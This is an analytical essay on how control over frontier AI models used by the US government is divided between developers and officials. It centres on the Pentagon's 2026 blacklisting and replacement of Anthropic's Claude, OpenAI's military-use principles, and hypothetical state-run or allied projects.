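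The limit on how much military AI one person can direct would be the easiest to quantify. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so three would have 1,500 to 3,000. If one armed robot could do one soldier's job, a reasonable threshold for alarm would be about that many robots obeying a single commander without any other human's approval.

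It would be a crude measure, since a few well-placed machines could be more useful for holding a capital than thousands of drones overseas. But Congress could ask the Pentagon for the number in a classified report every year, starting before the planned Autonomous Warfare Command opens in 2027.

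## Has control moved from companies to a narrow circle of officials?

Control over a government version of a frontier model consists of several powers: deciding what agencies may do with the model, training it to accept or refuse requests, choosing which models to build and who gets them, and cutting off the supply. These powers have not all moved in the same direction. Since 2024, officials have taken over most of the power to decide permitted uses. Developers still train the models and choose which ones to build, though the government can influence both. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is the best evidence of whether either side could do without the other.

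### Permitted uses

In September 2025 the companies still set the limits. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working for federal law enforcement because some tasks involved surveillance of US citizens. Its rules also limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration agency ICE could do with Claude. Two senior officials complained that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" and that Anthropic might be enforcing it selectively for political reasons. Some contractors could not easily switch, because in certain cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

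Anthropic's rules therefore had force partly because the government had few alternatives. About five months later, in late February 2026, it had more. OpenAI, Google and xAI had by then agreed to any lawful use of their tools, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), and xAI had just won approval for classified work. A developer that insisted on its own list of banned uses now had three competitors willing to accept any lawful use.

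The companies kept some influence. A source told Axios, for *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was offering Anthropic a deal by phone just as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data bought from brokers, including their locations, web browsing and finances. If the source is right, the Pentagon refused Anthropic a limit on bought data that it granted OpenAI three days later. OpenAI had faced heavy public criticism in between, so public pressure may have contributed as much to the change as the company did.

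OpenAI's position on weapons seems to have moved towards the Pentagon's. In February the company said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons systems. The principles it published in July, whose wording is close to the Pentagon's directive, do not require a human to approve each action a system takes, provided people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that chose its own targets within those bounds could satisfy the principles but would break the February promise as most people would read it. OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the promise and the principles are consistent.

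OpenAI says it will apply the principles case by case and build a "case law". It promises to share these precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows, but not with the public. Outsiders may therefore never learn how often, if ever, OpenAI refuses a use.

### Training and behaviour

The developers still train the models, and officials mostly accept or reject the result. Michael clearly resents this. In a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), he recalled that when Anthropic told him its values came from the Claude constitution, he asked, "What about our Constitution?"

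Officials can indirectly influence how models behave by sending a task to whichever supplier's model refuses least, and each developer knows this. Michael already compares the models. He told Vincent and other reporters that Grok was "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude and that each suited different missions. He was not talking about refusals, but the department could compare those too.

The appeals court's September ruling adds to this pressure, because a developer that trains its model to refuse something officials want now risks exclusion from defence work. That could change if the full appeals court takes the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

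### Which models exist and who gets them

The Pentagon spends too little on frontier AI to decide what the industry builds. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That is about 400 times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of its exclusion, but investors were evidently willing to fund it without the Pentagon as a customer.

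When companies rather than officials make the decisions about new models, a small group of directors and executives still makes them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a site critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes a safety committee on the board of the company's nonprofit that "supposedly" has the power to halt a model's release. Few outsiders could tell whether it has ever used that power.

Officials have had more success deciding who gets a finished model. The June export restrictions and the White House's requests to limit releases delayed access to models but didn't determine which ones the companies trained.

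A licensing system would give officials much more control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how rules might develop until regulators approve the largest training runs in advance and decide whether a risky model may be released. Companies would comply because only those that did could buy enough advanced chips. Trump's June executive order provides for voluntary testing and gives officials no such powers.

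### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic could each threaten the other over supply. When Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected, even though the dispute might have won his company business. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon should not be "threatening DPA against these companies". Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might cut off the Pentagon. He later described the department as "single-threaded on this one vendor" and said he had needed time to bring in others.

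On 27 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the department had to replace its best-established model during a war. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. It gave MeriTalk the same statement. The removal took 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth had allowed.

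Claude was probably hardest to replace in Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters article published in Military Times, reports that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir therefore had to rebuild parts of its software as well as connect a different model. Elsewhere in the department, developers faced losing AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching in Microsoft Excel.

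Many of the people who used Claude opposed the decision. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff thought it was "stupid", and a Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were deliberately slow to replace the tool. Another official said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". Resistance may have delayed the change, but a handful of senior officials were still able to make a large workforce give up a tool that many of its experts preferred.

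The decision also affected companies outside the department. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that 10 companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it.

Senior officials also controlled the exceptions. In a memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed units to keep Claude for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists", if senior leaders approved a plan to reduce the risk. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* adds that she prioritised removing Anthropic's products from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The need for such a memo suggests that the Pentagon depended on Claude. The number of exemptions granted is not public.

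Michael's account of the timing conflicts with the BBC's. He said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last week of September, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran. Some described this use as part of Maven. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who might have been describing an earlier period. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions while some units kept using Claude for other work.

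Michael's figure of "about 90%" is also hard to interpret, because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If the department moved the easiest systems first, the remaining 10% could have included the work that depended most on Claude.

Some use may have continued after October. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker. He also ruled out supply chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses to do. His denial was narrower than the department's statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Any remaining use might involve Mythos, the company's hacking model, which Michael had described in May as a separate matter for the whole government. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Mythos throughout the dispute.

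The replacement was still faster than some experts had expected. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished in just over seven, probably in part because it already had approval to use OpenAI's models with secret data. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, saw the same timeline as a sign of how hard replacement is, telling the BBC that these models are "not just plug and play".

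The Claude case was also a fairly mild test of dependence. Anthropic offered to help with the switch to other suppliers and couldn't turn off the models it had already delivered, so the Pentagon kept a working system while it looked for replacements. A supplier that suddenly shut down a live service would cause much more trouble. Rival models were also close to Claude in quality. If one developer pulled well ahead of the rest, replacing its model within seven months could leave the military with a clearly worse tool.

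### Transfer, retained control or mutual dependence

One reading of this evidence is that control has passed to officials. They set the general terms of use, excluded a company that resisted, and replaced its model against the wishes of many users. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that Michael, an under secretary, reaffirmed the ban in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The circle was therefore narrow too, since an under secretary could apparently hold to his position even when a cabinet member seemed to favour a different one.

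Officials gained only some control. They removed one company's limits and chose among products that other companies had already made. They did not write any model's values, and they could not have replaced Claude if OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused on the same grounds.

Another reading is that companies still hold control because they train and update the models. But withholding new models works well only if developers act together, and so far they have not: OpenAI signed when Anthropic held out. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer every developer the same terms and to settle with Anthropic, but it didn't make signing conditional on either.

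The evidence best fits mutual dependence. The government needs at least one frontier developer but doesn't need any particular one. Each developer can prosper without the Pentagon, as Anthropic's listing suggests, but it would struggle if officials kept blocking its products or frightening off its customers. Officials therefore have more bargaining power than any single company, but they are weaker against the industry as a whole because the government has no frontier model of its own.

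Anthropic's civilian agreement of October 2026 supports this reading. In February the President ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology, and eight months later the government agreed to buy it at a 40 percent discount. Business Today reports that the agreement covers the legislative and judicial branches as well as the executive, and that Anthropic estimates it could save the government $1 billion. If those savings come only from the discount, agencies would pay about $1.5 billion for usage with a list price of $2.5 billion. Anthropic says use by federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

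The agreement gives Anthropic little immediate control because agencies can leave. But as they build Claude into their work, leaving could become as slow as it was for the Pentagon. The agreement also shows that federal officials are divided, since some were buying from Anthropic while others called it a danger. That division helps a company survive a fight with one department.

### Staff who move between the Pentagon and the developers

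Describing companies and officials as separate sides is misleading if the same people work for both. Caroline Zier has worked in defence policy for more than 15 years, most recently as deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Broadband Breakfast reports that she now leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives. Its headline describes her as in charge of the company's limits on military AI, but the article gives only her job title.

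A former defence official could strengthen OpenAI's limits because she would know how the department interprets its own rules and where a vague promise would fail. But she might also share the department's assumptions about which uses are normal, and a company's refusal is most useful as a check when its staff judge a request differently from the officials. One appointment cannot show which effect is stronger, and there is no public count of such moves.

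In March the department planned a working group of its own officials and leaders from the frontier developers and cloud companies. OpenAI said it would join. The group could help both sides solve problems before they become public disputes, but it would also settle questions about surveillance and weapons without any judges, legislators or critics taking part.

### Who ought to set the limits

Michael argues that a supplier should not limit how an elected government uses its tools. "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to," he said in the podcast interview, noting that the department makes that decision itself when it buys from Boeing or Lockheed. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, according to Straight Arrow News' *Hegseth blacklists Anthropic from military business after Pentagon dispute*.

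Michael's best example is a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military has two minutes to shoot down. He says Anthropic told him, in front of 20 people, to call if he needed an exception, and that the company later denied this. Even if his account is wrong, the example is a good argument against any limit that would require the military to ask permission during an attack.

CDR Salamander supports him from experience, having served at the headquarters of the international force in Afghanistan. Some countries sent troops there but forbade them to fight. In his illustration, a district might have 2,500 soldiers but only 100 who could go on combat missions. This shows how much trouble outside limits cause for planners. But elected governments set those limits for their own troops, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether a company may do the same.

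The democratic argument is strong, but it supports control by Congress at least as much as control by an under secretary. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" requirement in a memo, without a vote in Congress. Michael told CBS News that law and Pentagon policy already barred AI from mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing", Michigan Public reported. But the Pentagon's directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons. If both uses were already forbidden, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department very little.

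OpenAI agrees that companies should not have the final say. In its July principles, it says that decisions about government use of AI belong to "accountable democratic institutions", not to "a small group of private actors". It took the same position in June, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). In the July post, it also said its role was to help "inform those decisions, not make them alone", and supported legislation on the riskiest military uses.

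OpenAI still keeps the right to refuse some government uses. It lists mass domestic surveillance among the uses it will not support, and says it may suspend or end a partnership with a government that persistently departs from OpenAI's principles. It also concedes that existing laws and oversight may not fully anticipate the risks of AI, and may sometimes need to change before a deployment is appropriate. This is close to Anthropic's argument. If the law does not yet address a risk, someone has to refuse the use until it does, and the supplier may be the only party outside the government that knows about the proposed use.

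OpenAI may already be violating one of the principles, which is that it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. There is little evidence that any official overseer has examined a frontier model on a classified network. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI offered oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. This could help reviewers read large volumes of AI records, but it would also make some of them customers of a company whose work they may need to examine. OpenAI promises that the reviewers alone will control the evidence and findings.

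Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the best-known defender of a supplier's refusal, argues that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. In its October petition, the company warned that the appeals court had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would also become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection, a refusal few people would call an attempt to run the war.

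One objection to company control is that nobody elected Amodei. A company can also write vague rules, enforce them unevenly and drop them when they become expensive. The officials who complained to Albergotti suspected Anthropic of writing vague rules and enforcing them unevenly. A company's refusal also does little to restrict the government when a rival will sign. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 may have been useful mainly because the dispute drew attention to surveillance with bought data before OpenAI strengthened its terms.

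A company's veto over how the government uses its model is hardest to justify in missile defence and easiest to justify for searches of Americans' records, which can usually wait for a court. A reasonable person could therefore deny companies any role during combat and still want them to refuse domestic surveillance until Congress passes a law on it. Limits on both should be set before the model is in use, so that no commander has to ask a company's permission.

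### State-run and joint projects

A state-run project would move all four parts of control to officials. The government would choose the permitted uses, train the model, decide whether to build a successor and own the supply. No company could refuse on principle, though individual engineers could still resign. By the measure used here, that would concentrate control much more than the present arrangement does.

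Public ownership would, however, give Congress much more leverage than it has over models that private investors pay for. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a training run of the size possible by 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A government project on that scale would probably need money from Congress, which could attach conditions. But if the money went through a classified budget, few legislators would know enough to use that leverage.

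Belfield prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or one country. If several governments had to agree before anyone changed the model's limits, more people could stop an abusive order. But the United States would lead the project, which would eventually absorb the remaining ones, so the choice between rival suppliers would disappear. How much the partnership spread control would depend on whether the allies had real votes and could inspect the system, or only received access to it.

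The table compares the options. The entries for the two hypothetical projects are inferences about how they would probably work.

| Part of control | Arrangement in late 2026 | State-run project | Allied public-private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Mostly officials, with some company limits | Officials | Member governments, if allies get a vote; otherwise mainly US officials |
| Model behaviour | Developers, under pressure from officials | Officials and the engineers they employ | Project staff, under jointly agreed rules |
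| Which models exist and who gets them | Developers, with government influence over release | Officials, within limits set by Congress's funding | Member governments and partner companies |
| Withdrawing supply | Either side, at a cost; easier for officials when rivals exist | Officials | The host country, unless allies hold copies |
| Who outside the US executive could refuse | Developers, one at a time | Congress, through funding | Allies and partner companies |
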